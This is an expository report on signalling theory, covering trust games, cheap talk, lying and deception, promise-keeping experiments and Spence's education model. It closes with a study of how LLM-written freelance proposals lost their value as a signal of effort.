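# Costly signalling and the problem of verifying sincerity: pooling and separating equilibria, and how to read a denial

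## Types, signals and beliefs: when a message carries information

Signalling theory is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It covers situations in which one party has information that another wants and must infer from the first party's actions. The economist Michael Spence (1973) used it in *Job Market Signaling* to explain how employers can infer ability from education. The biologist Amotz Zahavi similarly explained a strong deer's outsized antlers as a handicap that a fit animal can survive. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) treats these two models as the start of the subject, which has since spread to advertising, finance, bargaining and politics. The theory also applies to sincerity, because honest and dishonest people both want to be believed and so may say the same thing.

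An employer is considering paying for a new employee's training, and the employee promises to stay for some years afterwards. The training pays for itself if the employee stays, but the employer loses the money if the employee leaves for a competitor when the course ends. The sociologists Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, count this among the everyday problems of trust, along with buying a used car and paying a bribe.

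An employer can check a new employee's diploma by calling the university, but no similar call can verify a promise to stay, because its sincerity depends on what the employee intends to do when a better offer arrives. Until then, an employee who will stay and one who will leave may keep the same hours and do the same work. Asking again doesn't help, because someone who plans to leave has every reason to give the same answer. Past conduct helps to the extent that earlier temptations resembled this one.

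Game theorists call the private fact about the employee the *type*, which here is either honest or dishonest. The employee is the *sender*, who knows the type and acts first. The employer is the *receiver*, who observes the act and responds. A *signal* is any observable act or statement from which the receiver may infer the type. The promise is one signal, and moving near the workplace is another. The *prior* is the receiver's probability for a type before seeing the signal, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards.

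### The trust game

Przepiorka and Diekmann reduced such problems to a small game for their laboratory experiments. A truster moves first and either trusts or stays out. If the truster trusts, a trustee either honours or abuses that trust.

| What happens | Truster receives | Trustee receives |
|---|---|---|
| Truster stays out | 5 (P) | 5 (P) |
| Truster trusts, trustee honours | 10 (R) | 10 (R) |
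| Truster trusts, trustee abuses | −10 (S) | 20 (T) |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A trustee who cares only about the payoff chooses 20 over 10. A truster who expects this stays out, so both end with 5 although each could have had 10.

Some trustees still honour trust. Przepiorka and Diekmann note that they may do so because they would feel guilty about cheating, have no opportunity to cheat, or want to protect their reputation. A trustee who will honour trust for any of these reasons counts as honest here. The truster's difficulty is that honest and dishonest trustees look alike.

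How sure must the truster be? Let *p* be the probability that the trustee is honest. Trusting then brings 10 with probability *p* and −10 with probability 1 − *p*, which averages 20*p* − 10. Staying out brings 5 for certain. Trusting pays only if

20*p* − 10 > 5, that is, if *p* > 0.75.

This figure is the *trust threshold*, (P − S)/(R − S). It is high because the truster stands to gain 5 and lose 15 compared with staying out, and so needs odds of better than 3 to 1. A truster who dislikes risk would need even better odds. This threshold applies to people who meet only once. In the experiments, an honest trustee could go on playing for three rounds on average, so the truster stood to collect 30 from an honest partner, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.375.

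Now suppose that six in ten trustees are honest, a prior of 0.6. Trusting yields 2 on average, less than the 5 from staying out, so the truster stays out. The truster and the honest trustee each forgo a gain of 5, and the dishonest trustee misses out on the 20. Every trustee therefore has a motive to persuade the truster that they are honest.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

How far a message should move the truster depends on how often each type would send it. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the trustee is honest divided by the probability that the trustee is dishonest. A prior of 0.6 gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The rule is then

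posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that an honest sender sends the signal divided by the probability that a dishonest one does. Dividing odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

Suppose nine in ten honest trustees promise to behave, and nine in ten dishonest trustees promise it too. The likelihood ratio is 1, so hearing the promise should not change the truster's belief. *Updating odds*, a University of Dundee teaching text on forensic evidence, makes the same point in general terms, explaining that evidence that supports two competing propositions equally leaves their odds unchanged. If only three in ten dishonest trustees make the promise, the ratio is 3, the odds of honesty rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the probability of honesty becomes 0.82.

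A rare signal can still be strong. If a tenth of honest trustees send it and a hundredth of dishonest ones do, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the truster's belief that the trustee is honest rises from 0.6 to 0.94. Conversely, knowing that an honest person would certainly say something gives only the numerator of the ratio. The truster also has to ask how often a dishonest person would say it.

The same calculation shows how strong a signal must be to reach the trust threshold. A probability of 0.75 is odds of 3, so a truster who starts from odds of 1.5 (a probability of 0.6) needs a signal that honest senders are more than twice as likely to send as dishonest ones. A truster who starts from a probability of 0.3 needs one that honest senders are more than seven times as likely to send.

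### Signals and indices

Bayes' rule works for any evidence, including evidence that nobody chose to give. Spence divided the attributes an employer can observe in an applicant into *signals* and *indices*. Education is a signal, since applicants can acquire more of it by spending time and money. Race and sex are indices, which applicants cannot alter. Age is also an index, because applicants have no control over how it changes. Sociologists who study trust also distinguish *signs* from signals, as Przepiorka and Berger (2017) do in *Signaling Theory Evolving*.

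Spence took the words "signal" and "index" from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who distinguished them slightly differently. According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis contrasted signals of intention that a state can send "on the cheap" with indices, which are too costly or too much a part of what the state is to be used that way. Expensive conduct can therefore be an index in Jervis's sense. The rest of this report follows Spence, who counts anything the sender can choose to do as a signal, however much it costs.

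The distinction matters because it determines where the likelihood ratio comes from. Suppose older employees leave after training less often than younger ones. An employer can look up the two rates, and applicants cannot change them. Applicants can, however, choose what to promise. If employers began to fund training for everybody who used a certain form of words, applicants who planned to leave would learn to use it too, and the ratio would move towards 1. Dishonest senders decide whether to send a signal based on how they expect the receiver to respond, and the receiver's response depends on how many dishonest senders send it. To find the likelihood ratio for a signal, one has to solve for both at once.

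### Pooling, separating and partial pooling

The solution is an equilibrium: a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Signalling games have three main kinds.

In a *pooling equilibrium* all types send the same signal, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. In a *separating equilibrium* different types send different signals, so the receiver learns the sender's type. In a *partial pooling* equilibrium some dishonest senders imitate the honest and some do not, so the signal is informative but not conclusive. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *Finding PBE in Signaling Games* gives an example. If all clever students go to MIT and the others go to either MIT or Harvard, then a Harvard student must be one of the others, while an MIT student could be either type.

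Signals can vary without carrying any information. Sobel points out that all types might choose at random among several signals, each type using the same probabilities. The receiver then learns nothing from whichever signal is sent.

A group of 100 trustees, 60 of them honest, illustrates the three cases with the prior still at 0.6. All 60 send a signal, and the number of dishonest trustees who copy it varies.

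| Dishonest trustees who imitate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior after the signal | Average payoff from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 40 (separating) | infinite | 1 | 10 |
| 10 of 40 | 4 | 0.86 | 7.1 |
| 20 of 40 | 2 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 30 of 40 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| All 40 (pooling) | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |

With separation, the posterior probability that a trustee is honest is 1 if the trustee sends the signal and 0 otherwise. With pooling, it stays at 0.6. If half of the dishonest trustees imitate the honest ones, 80 of the 100 trustees send the signal and 60 of those are honest, so the posterior for a sender is 0.75. The 20 who stay silent are all dishonest. Since staying out yields 5, the truster should trust senders of the signal in the upper two rows and stay out in the lower two, and is indifferent in the middle row.

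The players' incentives explain the middle row. Suppose the signal costs every dishonest trustee the same amount, and less than the 15 they would gain from being trusted. If the truster trusted everybody who sent it, all 40 dishonest trustees would imitate, the posterior would fall to 0.6, and the truster would stop trusting. If the truster trusted no senders, no dishonest trustee would imitate. Some can keep imitating while others abstain only if both choices leave them equally well off, which requires the truster to trust senders some of the time. The truster will do that only when trusting and staying out are equally good, which happens at a posterior of exactly 0.75.

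This reasoning uses *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, the standard solution for such games. In such an equilibrium, each party's strategy is the best response to the other's, given that party's beliefs, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a procedure for finding one, in which the analyst guesses what each type of sender does, uses Bayes' rule to work out what the receiver would then believe, finds the receiver's best response to those beliefs, and checks whether any type of sender would gain by doing something else.

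If honest trustees buy a certificate and dishonest ones do not, the truster concludes that certificate holders are honest and trusts only them. A dishonest trustee who bought one would then collect 20 instead of 5, so this is an equilibrium only if the certificate costs dishonest trustees at least 15 and honest trustees no more than 5. Otherwise, at least one type would gain by deviating. Bayes' rule does not determine the receiver's belief after a signal that no type sends, which is one reason a single game can have several equilibria.

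### Equilibrium and the successful lie

An equilibrium describes a settled pattern, so one successful lie neither establishes it nor rules it out. Spence described the pattern as a loop. An employer starts with beliefs about what each level of education implies and offers wages accordingly. Applicants decide how much education to get based on those wages. The employer hires some of them, finds out how productive they are, and revises the beliefs. The market is in equilibrium when this process leaves the employer's beliefs unchanged, and Spence called such beliefs self-confirming. Applicants go through the loop once or a few times, while the employer remains in the market and gains experience.

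Two kinds of cheating differ in whether the truster is mistaken about the odds. In the first, a trustee forges a certificate that trusters think nobody can forge. The truster wrongly assigns a posterior of 1 to the forger being honest, and the forger gets 20. This works because the truster is wrong about the likelihood ratio, and it becomes harder to repeat as cheated trusters compare notes. In the second, the cheat is one of the 20 imitators in the middle row of the table. A truster who trusts this person also loses, but knew beforehand that one in four senders of the signal is dishonest. This kind of deception can go on indefinitely because it gives trusters no reason to revise their beliefs.

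Experience corrects beliefs only about what the receiver observes. Spence noted that if some applicants expect poor treatment in a market and avoid it, the employers there get no data about them, so a false belief can persist. The truster with a prior of 0.6 who always stays out is in a similar position, and would never find out if the true share of honest trustees were 0.9.

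## Why an assurance that costs nothing cannot tell honest from dishonest

Suppose each trustee in the trust game can say something before the truster decides. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make, binds no one and cannot be checked. "You can rely on me" meets all three conditions. With the payoffs of the previous section and a prior of 0.6, no such statement can persuade the truster to trust an honest trustee.

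The argument has three premises. Both types want to be trusted, which raises an honest trustee's payoff from 5 to 10 and a dishonest trustee's from 5 to 20. Giving the assurance does not lower either type's payoff. The truster cares about the assurance only for what it implies about the trustee's type.

Suppose trustees can choose among any number of sentences, and let *q* be the probability that the truster trusts after hearing a given one. An honest trustee then expects 5 + 5*q* and a dishonest one 5 + 15*q*. Both amounts rise with *q*, so every trustee picks a sentence with the highest *q*, and all the sentences in use must have the same *q*. The truster's posteriors, averaged over everything trustees say, must equal the prior of 0.6, so at least one sentence in use leaves the truster's belief at 0.6 or lower. That is below the trust threshold of 0.75, so the truster stays out after hearing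 it, and its *q* is 0. The other sentences in use have the same *q*, so the truster stays out after those too. No unused sentence would win any trust either, because trustees would switch to it if it did.

The proof covers every possible sentence, so an eloquent or solemn assurance works no better than a plain one. Trustees can still use different words. Honest trustees might favour a phrase that raises the truster's belief in their honesty from 0.6 to 0.7, but the truster would still stay out. If the prior were 0.9, by the same reasoning the truster would trust everybody, whatever they said. Honest and dishonest trustees pool in the sense that matters to them, because their words never change how the truster treats them. A denial of wrongdoing that nobody can check is an assurance of this kind.

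### When the types want different things

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use two versions of a hiring decision to show how much depends on whether both types want the same response. A company has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and doesn't know whether Sally's ability is high or low. In the first version, Sally likes only the job that suits her. The demanding job gives her 2 if her ability is high and 0 if it is low, while the undemanding job gives her 1 if her ability is low and 0 if it is high. She can tell the company her ability, and it can believe her. In the second version, the demanding job pays better, so even with low ability she gets 2 from it and only 1 from the other. She now wants the company to think her ability is high whether or not it is, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

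Farrell and Rabin call a claim *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. Even such a claim has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the company ignores Sally and she might as well talk nonsense. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium absurd in the first version, since people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Asking that doesn't help in the trust game, because both types would want to be believed.

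Between these extremes, vague claims can be informative where precise ones can't, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in 1982. Suppose ability runs from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and an employer sets the pay and difficulty of a job to match the score it expects. Each applicant would like to pass for 10 points better than the truth, but no more, since a job that is too hard is unpleasant. Exact scores are useless because everyone would add 10, and if the employer subtracted 10 to correct for this, everyone would add 20.

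But suppose applicants can say only "below 30" or "above 30". The employer then estimates their score as 15 or 65. An applicant who scores 20 would like to pass for 30, which is nearer to 15 than to 65, and so tells the truth. Lying would raise the employer's estimate too far above the score the applicant wants. One who scores 40 would like to pass for 50, which is nearer to 65, and truthfully says "above 30". An applicant who scores exactly 30 is indifferent, because the desired 40 is 25 points from either estimate. If applicants wanted to pass for 25 points better than they are, rather than 10, even these two statements would carry no information.

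Sellers seem to use costless signals to show that they want a quick sale. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) reports that, across millions of online bargaining interactions, items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Any seller can list a round price, but a patient seller who did so would get lower offers in exchange for a speed that this seller doesn't much want. A costless assurance can't separate honest from dishonest trustees in the same way, because the truster can only trust or stay out, and both kinds of trustee prefer to be trusted.

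Farrell and Rabin call a statement about plans *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. In their example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I'll hunt the stag" is self-committing, because a hunter does best to hunt the stag if the other will too. It isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt the stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the statement is worthless. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would help the hunters a good deal. A dishonest trustee's promise is neither self-committing nor self-signalling, because the trustee gets 20 by breaking it and 10 by keeping it, whether or not the truster believes it.

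### When lying has a price

Many people dislike lying, and some lies are expensive to prepare or carry legal risks, so what they say is no longer cheap talk. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a sender who has the kind of bias Crawford and Sobel described and also loses by misreporting. The sender knows a quantity *x*, wants the receiver to believe *x* + *b*, and sends a report *m*. The sender loses (*x̂* − *x* − *b*)² when the receiver believes *x̂*, plus *k*(*m* − *x*)² for misreporting, where a larger *k* means a larger loss from the same misreport.

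Suppose the receiver knows the usual amount of exaggeration and corrects for it. Raising the report by a point then raises the receiver's estimate by about a point, which adds 2*b* to the sender's payoff when the estimate is right. The extra lying subtracts 2*k*(*m* − *x*). These balance when *m* − *x* = *b*/*k*, and the exaggeration in the model approaches this amount as *x* grows. If a referee wants a student to seem 10 points better than the truth and *k* is one half, the referee's letter overstates the student by close to 20 points. The reader takes off the same amount and learns the truth. The referee gains nothing from exaggerating but can't stop, because the reader would mark down an accurate letter too.

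Credulous listeners have a similar effect even if lying is free. Suppose a fraction *α* of investors take a stock analyst's report literally, the rest see through it, and the analyst wants investors to overestimate by *b* on average. The report then overstates the truth by *b*/*α*. If *b* is 10 and a quarter of investors are credulous, the report overstates by 40 points. Only the credulous quarter believe it, so the average error is the 10 points the analyst wanted. Each credulous investor is misled more when fewer investors are credulous.

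These results depend on a scale with no upper limit. Kartik and colleagues note that when the scale has a limit, senders near the top run out of room to exaggerate and have to send the same report. "I am honest" is already at the top of its scale. An honest trustee can't claim anything stronger, so a mild dislike of lying won't separate honest trustees from dishonest ones.

A dislike of breaking promises can help in a different way, by turning some dishonest trustees into honest ones. Suppose a trustee who promises to honour trust and then abuses it feels a loss worth *c*. Abuse now pays 20 − *c* and honouring still pays 10, so any trustee with a *c* above 10 keeps the promise. In the group of 100 trustees, 60 of them honest, a truster should trust those who promise if more than 15 of the other 40 have a *c* above 10, since more than 75 in 100 will then honour trust. All 100 still make the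 promise, so it doesn't help the truster tell them apart. A legal penalty for a proven lie could also lead some dishonest trustees to keep their promises.

People who feel guilty about deceiving others may also look for a gentler way to do it. *The Hidden Value of Lying* (Khalmetski, 2013) models an adviser who earns a commission if the client invests, and whose guilt grows with the gap between the client's hopes and the result. The adviser sometimes has no information about the investment. In one equilibrium, advisers who have bad news and feel little guilt claim to have good news. In another, some advisers pretend not to know, and the client still invests but with lower hopes. A ban on explicit lies can push advisers from the first equilibrium to the second. This may leave the client worse off, because pretending not to know causes less guilt and so tempts more advisers who have bad news.

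### Lying and deceiving

The exaggerated reference and the evasive adviser show that a false statement and a false belief can each occur without the other. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false, regardless of how anyone takes it. A sender deceives by choosing a message that leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have.

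A referee who adds 20 points to a score is lying but does not deceive a reader who subtracts 20. Sobel calls this kind of lie puffery. A sender can deceive without lying by choosing true statements in order to mislead, which is called paltering. A receiver who ignores all messages can't be deceived, since no message would have brought them closer to the truth. So if everybody says "I am honest" and the truster ignores it, a dishonest trustee who says it has lied without deceiving anyone.

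Under partial pooling, dishonest trustees do deceive with the same words. In the middle row of the previous section's table, 20 of the 40 dishonest trustees copied the honest signal. Each imitator leaves the truster 75% confident that the trustee is honest, whereas silence would have revealed the dishonesty. The truster's beliefs about the group are correct, but the truster is still deceived about each imitator. Deception in Sobel's sense is therefore possible even when the receiver is fully rational.

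### An experiment with a reason to lie

Kawagoe and Takizawa (2005), in *Why Lying Pays*, tested whether people talk and listen as the theory predicts by having Japanese undergraduates play three cheap-talk games. The sender was type A or type B with equal probability and could say only "I am type A" or "I am type B". The receiver then acted as if facing type A or type B, or hedged. Everyone knew the payoffs, partners were anonymous and changed every round, and players took both roles over 13 rounds. In the third game, type A wanted to be recognised and type B did not. The table gives the sender's payoff first.

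| Sender | Receiver acts as if type A | Receiver acts as if type B | Receiver hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Type B | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |

If the receiver believed "I am type A", a type B sender would also say it and get 3 instead of 2. The receiver would then be back at even odds, where hedging is best. In every equilibrium of this game, the receiver hedges.

In the two sessions devoted to this game and one of the others, 64 of 78 type A senders said they were type A, and so did 54 of 78 type B senders. The likelihood ratio was about 1.2, which moves a belief from 0.5 to only 0.54. The senders came close to the prediction, although just under a third of type B senders did not claim to be type A. Receivers were further from it, hedging only a little over half the time after hearing "I am type A" and acting on the claim about a third of the time. Acting on it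 earned about 2.6 on average, compared with 3 for hedging. Even if every type A sender tells the truth, believing the claim earns more than hedging only if more than half of type B senders do too.

Kawagoe and Takizawa call this *truth bias*, a term from communication research for the presumption that other people are telling the truth. It is striking here because the players had played both roles. In the session with individual records, four of the 13 players hid their type as senders and still tended to believe other senders. Play showed no sign of settling into the equilibrium, though the players had only 13 rounds to learn.

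Most senders in the other two games told the truth. When both types wanted to be recognised, 96% did so, as the theory predicts. In the remaining game, a sender got 4 if the receiver hedged, 3 if the receiver guessed the type correctly and 2 if the receiver guessed wrong. Both types would have done best by leaving the receiver uninformed, yet 85% told the truth. Truth-telling is one equilibrium of that game, but most theories of equilibrium selection predict the babbling one.

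### Promises between strangers

Behaviour departs further from the prediction when people make promises. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students in California play a trust game once, anonymously. If the truster stayed out, each player got $5, or $7 in another version. If the truster trusted, the trustee could take $14 and leave the truster nothing, or take $10 and let a die roll decide the truster's payoff, which was $12 with a probability of five in six and otherwise nothing. A truster who ended up with nothing could not tell whether the trustee had cheated or the die had come up badly, so no one could prove a promise false. In some sessions the trustee could first send the truster a free-form note. The table combines the $5 and $7 versions.

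| | Trustees who honoured trust | Trusters who trusted |
|---|---|---|
| No notes allowed | 32 of 93 (34%) | 36 of 93 (39%) |
| Notes allowed, trustee promised | 38 of 48 (79%) | 38 of 48 (79%) |
| Notes allowed, trustee did not promise | 14 of 43 (33%) | 16 of 43 (37%) |

For selfish players, the notes should have made no difference. But 73% of the trustees who honoured trust had promised to, compared with 26% of those who abused it, a likelihood ratio of 2.9. Of the 39 who abused trust, 29 had made no promise, although a false one carried no penalty. Trusting was worthwhile if the probability of trust being honoured was above 0.5 in one version of the game and 0.7 in the other. Trustees kept 79% of their promises, so trusters were right to respond to them.

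Promises seem to have changed conduct as well as revealing it. The share of trustees who honoured trust rose from 34% to 57% when they could write to the truster. It would have stayed at 34% if the notes had only distinguished trustees who were going to honour trust anyway from those who were not. Letting the truster write to the trustee instead did not make trustees more trustworthy.

There are two main explanations of why promises work. Charness and Dufwenberg favour *guilt aversion*, in which people dislike falling short of what others expect of them, and a promise raises those expectations. Trustees who honoured trust did guess that trusters expected more of them. The alternative is that people dislike breaking their word as such. *Why do people keep their promises* (Vanberg, 2008) found that changes in expectations could not account for the effect of promises. Ismayilov used a design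 in which some notes never reached the truster, so a promise in them couldn't have raised the truster's expectations. Among trustees whose notes did not arrive, 39% of those who had promised were trustworthy, compared with 11% of those who had not. For delivered notes, the figures were 59% and 45%. This supports the second explanation, although people who choose to promise may also be more trustworthy to begin with.

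Fear of the experimenter's disapproval is a less likely cause. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, with results statistically indistinguishable from the original. The form of the message does matter. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the free-form note with a ready-made promise that trustees could send or not, and it worked much less well. Standard declarations and tick-box assurances may also work less well, since they resemble the ready-made promise more than the handwritten note.

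Sally's case is closer to talk about a hidden ability than to talk about a future choice. Charness and Dufwenberg (2009) tested such talk in *Participation*, with 510 participants. Only the agents knew their own talent, and two-thirds of them had low talent. If an employer hired nobody, both sides got $5. A low-talent agent who was hired could take a simple job that paid both sides $7, or a difficult one that paid the agent $10 and the employer nothing. The share of low-talent agents who took the simple job rose from 40% without notes to 78% when agents could write to employers. Of the 28 low-talent agents who could write, 14 admitted their low talent and offered to take the simple job, while only six claimed high talent. Employers hired 13 of the 14, and all 13 kept their word.

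In a second version there was no simple job, and a low-talent agent who stepped aside got the same $5 as if the employer had hired nobody. Notes then made almost no difference, with 15% stepping aside without them and 19% with them. Free notes had worked in the first version, where an honest low-talent agent still ended up better off than one who wasn't hired.

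## When a cost separates two types, and how cheaper imitation undoes it

A costly signal can reveal ability where free notes could not, and Spence worked out when it will. The types are now high and low ability, and a low-ability applicant who poses as a high-ability one corresponds to the dishonest trustee in the trust game.

### Spence's model

An employer can't tell two groups of applicants apart before hiring. Low-ability workers produce 1 and high-ability workers produce 2. Applicants can get an amount *y* of education, which in this model doesn't affect their output. It costs low-ability applicants *y* and high-ability applicants *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money.

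Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** of education has high ability and anyone with less has low ability, and so pays 2 to the first group and 1 to the second. An applicant should then get either no education or exactly *y\**, because any amount in between, or beyond *y\**, adds cost without raising the wage.

A low-ability applicant ends up with 1 by buying no education and 2 − *y\** by buying it. A high-ability applicant compares 1 with 2 − *y\**/2. The employer's beliefs come true if only high-ability applicants buy, which requires

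2 − *y\** < 1 and 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, or together 1 < *y\** < 2.

If *y\** is 1.5, a low-ability applicant who got that much education would net 0.5 instead of 1, while a high-ability applicant nets 1.25 instead of 1, so only high-ability applicants get it. The employer hires both kinds, finds that every educated worker produces 2, and has no reason to change the wages.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 works, and nothing in the market selects one. Thresholds of 1.1 and 1.9 sort applicants equally well, but high-ability workers keep 1.45 under the first and only 1.05 under the second. Spence used this to show how equally able men and women could face different requirements. If employers judge each sex by its own record, they might expect 1.1 from men and 1.9 from women, and their experience with new employees would confirm both beliefs. Women would need more education to prove the same ability,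 even though no employer was prejudiced.

An education requirement can also persist when it gives the employer no information about ability. Suppose half the applicants have low ability, and the employer believes that everyone with less education than *y\** has low ability, while those with *y\** or more are the same mix as all applicants. The educated then earn the average of 1.5 and the rest earn 1. If reaching *y\** costs low-ability applicants less than the 0.5 they gain in wages, both types do it. The employer then never meets an uneducated applicant and so never tests the belief, and applicants keep getting the qualification.

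### The two conditions in general form

Two conditions decide whether a signal separates the types. The *participation condition* is that a high-ability sender still gains after paying for the signal. The *imitation condition* is that a low-ability sender loses by copying it. If the gain is what a sender gets from being taken for the better type instead of the worse one, they are

cost to the high type < gain to the high type, and

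cost to the low type > gain to the low type.

In Spence's model, each type gains 1 from signalling, at a cost of *y\**/2 for one type and *y\** for the other. The certificate in the trust game had to meet the same two conditions, with gains of 5 for honest trustees and 15 for dishonest ones.

A high cost alone does not satisfy both conditions. Suppose a job is worth $1,000 to every applicant and the employer charges a fee to apply. Both types will pay a fee of $600, and neither will pay $1,200. No flat fee will separate them, because the two types have the same cost and the same gain.

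A signal can separate two types only if they differ in what it costs them or in what they gain from it. Education separates Spence's applicants because it costs one group twice as much as the other. A signal that costs everyone the same can also work if the gains differ. Suppose an employer tests applicants on site, and able applicants pass half the time while others pass a tenth of the time. The trip costs everyone $200. It is worthwhile for able applicants, who can expect $500, but not for the others, who can expect $100. As Rasmusen (2005) points out in *Signalling*, the signal may even cost able applicants nothing. If they enjoy studying and others find it a burden, an employer can recognise them by their education.

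Where senders can choose how much of a signal to send, the amount has to lie between

(low type's gain ÷ low type's cost per unit) and (high type's gain ÷ high type's cost per unit).

An amount of the signal that separates the two types exists only if each unit costs the low type more, relative to what that type gains, than it costs the high type. This requirement is usually called the *single-crossing property*. The name comes from a diagram of pay against education, in which each line joins the combinations that a worker likes equally well. In Spence's model, a low-ability worker needs 1 more in pay to make up for each extra unit of education and a high-ability worker needs 0.5 more, so a line for one type can cross a line for the other only once. Wherever they cross, an offer of one more unit of education for 0.75 more in pay will attract only high-ability workers.

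A difference in cost is necessary to separate the two types, but not sufficient. Spence supposed that education came only in lumps of 1 and 3 units. One unit costs a low-ability applicant no more than the gain of 1, so it doesn't keep imitators out. Three units cost a high-ability applicant 1.5, which is more than the gain. Applicants then can't signal their ability, although education is still twice as expensive for one type as for the other. Spence also observed that some things people could acquire as a signal cost far more than the signal would gain them. People don't buy houses to impress lenders, for example, so a lender can treat home ownership as an index.

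### Rasmusen's numbers

In Rasmusen's version, half the workers produce 2 and half produce 5.5. Each worker can get educated at a cost of 8 divided by ability, which is 4 for the low type and 1.45 for the high type. Employers compete for workers, so they pay what they expect a worker to produce.

If education separates the types, it raises a worker's pay from 2 to 5.5. A low-ability worker gets 2 without education and 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 with it, so stays uneducated. A high-ability worker gets 2 without it and 4.05 with it. Both conditions hold, but the imitation condition holds by only 0.5. Because education raises pay by 3.5, a low-ability worker will also get educated once it costs that worker less than 3.5.

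A signal that separates types when the reward is modest may fail when the reward grows, just as it may when the signal becomes cheaper. Rasmusen raises the higher ability from 5.5 to 12 and changes nothing else. Education now costs the high type only 0.67, so the gap in costs widens. But a low-ability worker who passed for high ability would get 12 − 4 = 8 instead of 2, so separation breaks down. In one resulting equilibrium, all workers buy education and earn the average of 7, because employers would take anyone without it for a low-ability worker.

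If abilities are again 2 and 5.5, but the cost of education falls to 3 for low-ability workers only, education can no longer separate the types. If every low-ability worker bought it, educated workers would earn the average of 3.75, leaving a low-ability worker with 0.75. So only some of them imitate. Their number grows until the wage for educated workers falls to 5, at which point a low-ability worker gets 2 with or without education. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

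| Low type's cost of education | Share of low types who imitate | Wage for educated workers | Probability that an educated worker has high ability | What a high type keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 5.5 | 1 | 4.05 |
| 3 | one in six | 5 | 0.86 | 3.55 |
| 2.5 | two in five | 4.5 | 0.71 | 3.05 |
| 2 | three in four | 4 | 0.57 | 2.55 |
| 1.5 | all | 3.75 | 0.5 | 2.30 |

Cheaper imitation gradually weakens the signal. Until the cost of imitation falls below 1.75, low-ability workers gain nothing from the saving, because lower wages for educated workers cancel it out. High-ability workers lose from the lower wages, although their own costs haven't changed.

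High-ability workers can still set themselves apart if they can buy more of the signal. Rasmusen also lets workers choose any amount of education. At the original costs, the smallest amount that separates the types is 0.875 units, which costs the low type exactly 3.5 and the high type 1.27. High-ability workers would be willing to buy up to about 2.4 units. If the low type's cost per unit halved from 4 to 2, the smallest amount that separates them would double to 1.75 units and cost the high type 2.55. If the low type's cost fell to 1.45, the same as the high type's, no amount would separate the types.

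### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

A letter tailored to a job takes time to write, and a weak or uninterested applicant may not think it worth the time. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write one in seconds. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how this affected hiring on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them, from January 2021 to July 2024.

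An LLM measured tailoring by marking each proposal against the job post on nine criteria, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five criteria, which counted double, concerned the particular job, such as whether the applicant had evidently read the post and understood the goal. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker scored nothing on these five. The other four covered general matters such as clear English and a professional tone. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a sample that people also marked, the LLM differed from a human marker no more than two human markers differed from each other.

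Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employers were willing to pay more for tailored proposals. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring (about 3 points) improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as a price cut of $25.67. Employers placed no detectable value on general polish by itself. Freelancers scored higher on applications they spent longer on than usual. Among those who got the job, freelancers with higher scores were more likely to complete it with a five-star rating, largely because both the score and the rating were associated with more time spent on the application. So tailoring seems to have worked as a signal of effort, and effort predicted good work.

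By the spring of 2024, one standard deviation in score was worth $14.85 instead of $25.67, and each extra point was worth about a third of what it had been. Scores no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job well. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among those AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still see differences between proposals, but those differences were no longer very informative.

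Galdin and Silbert then used a simulation to estimate how losing this signal affects who gets hired. They fitted a model in Spence's style to data from before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals so that employers saw only prices, reputations and other basic facts. In the simulated market, the share of jobs going to the most able fifth of workers fell by 19%, the share going to the least able fifth rose by 14%, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers were hired less often partly because they tended to charge more, and without proposals they had little to justify the higher price.

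These are simulated changes in hiring, not observed ones. The simulation shows an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight. It also assumes that able workers find it easier to put effort into an application, which the data don't test directly. This assumption matters because each worker's ability is estimated partly from that effort.

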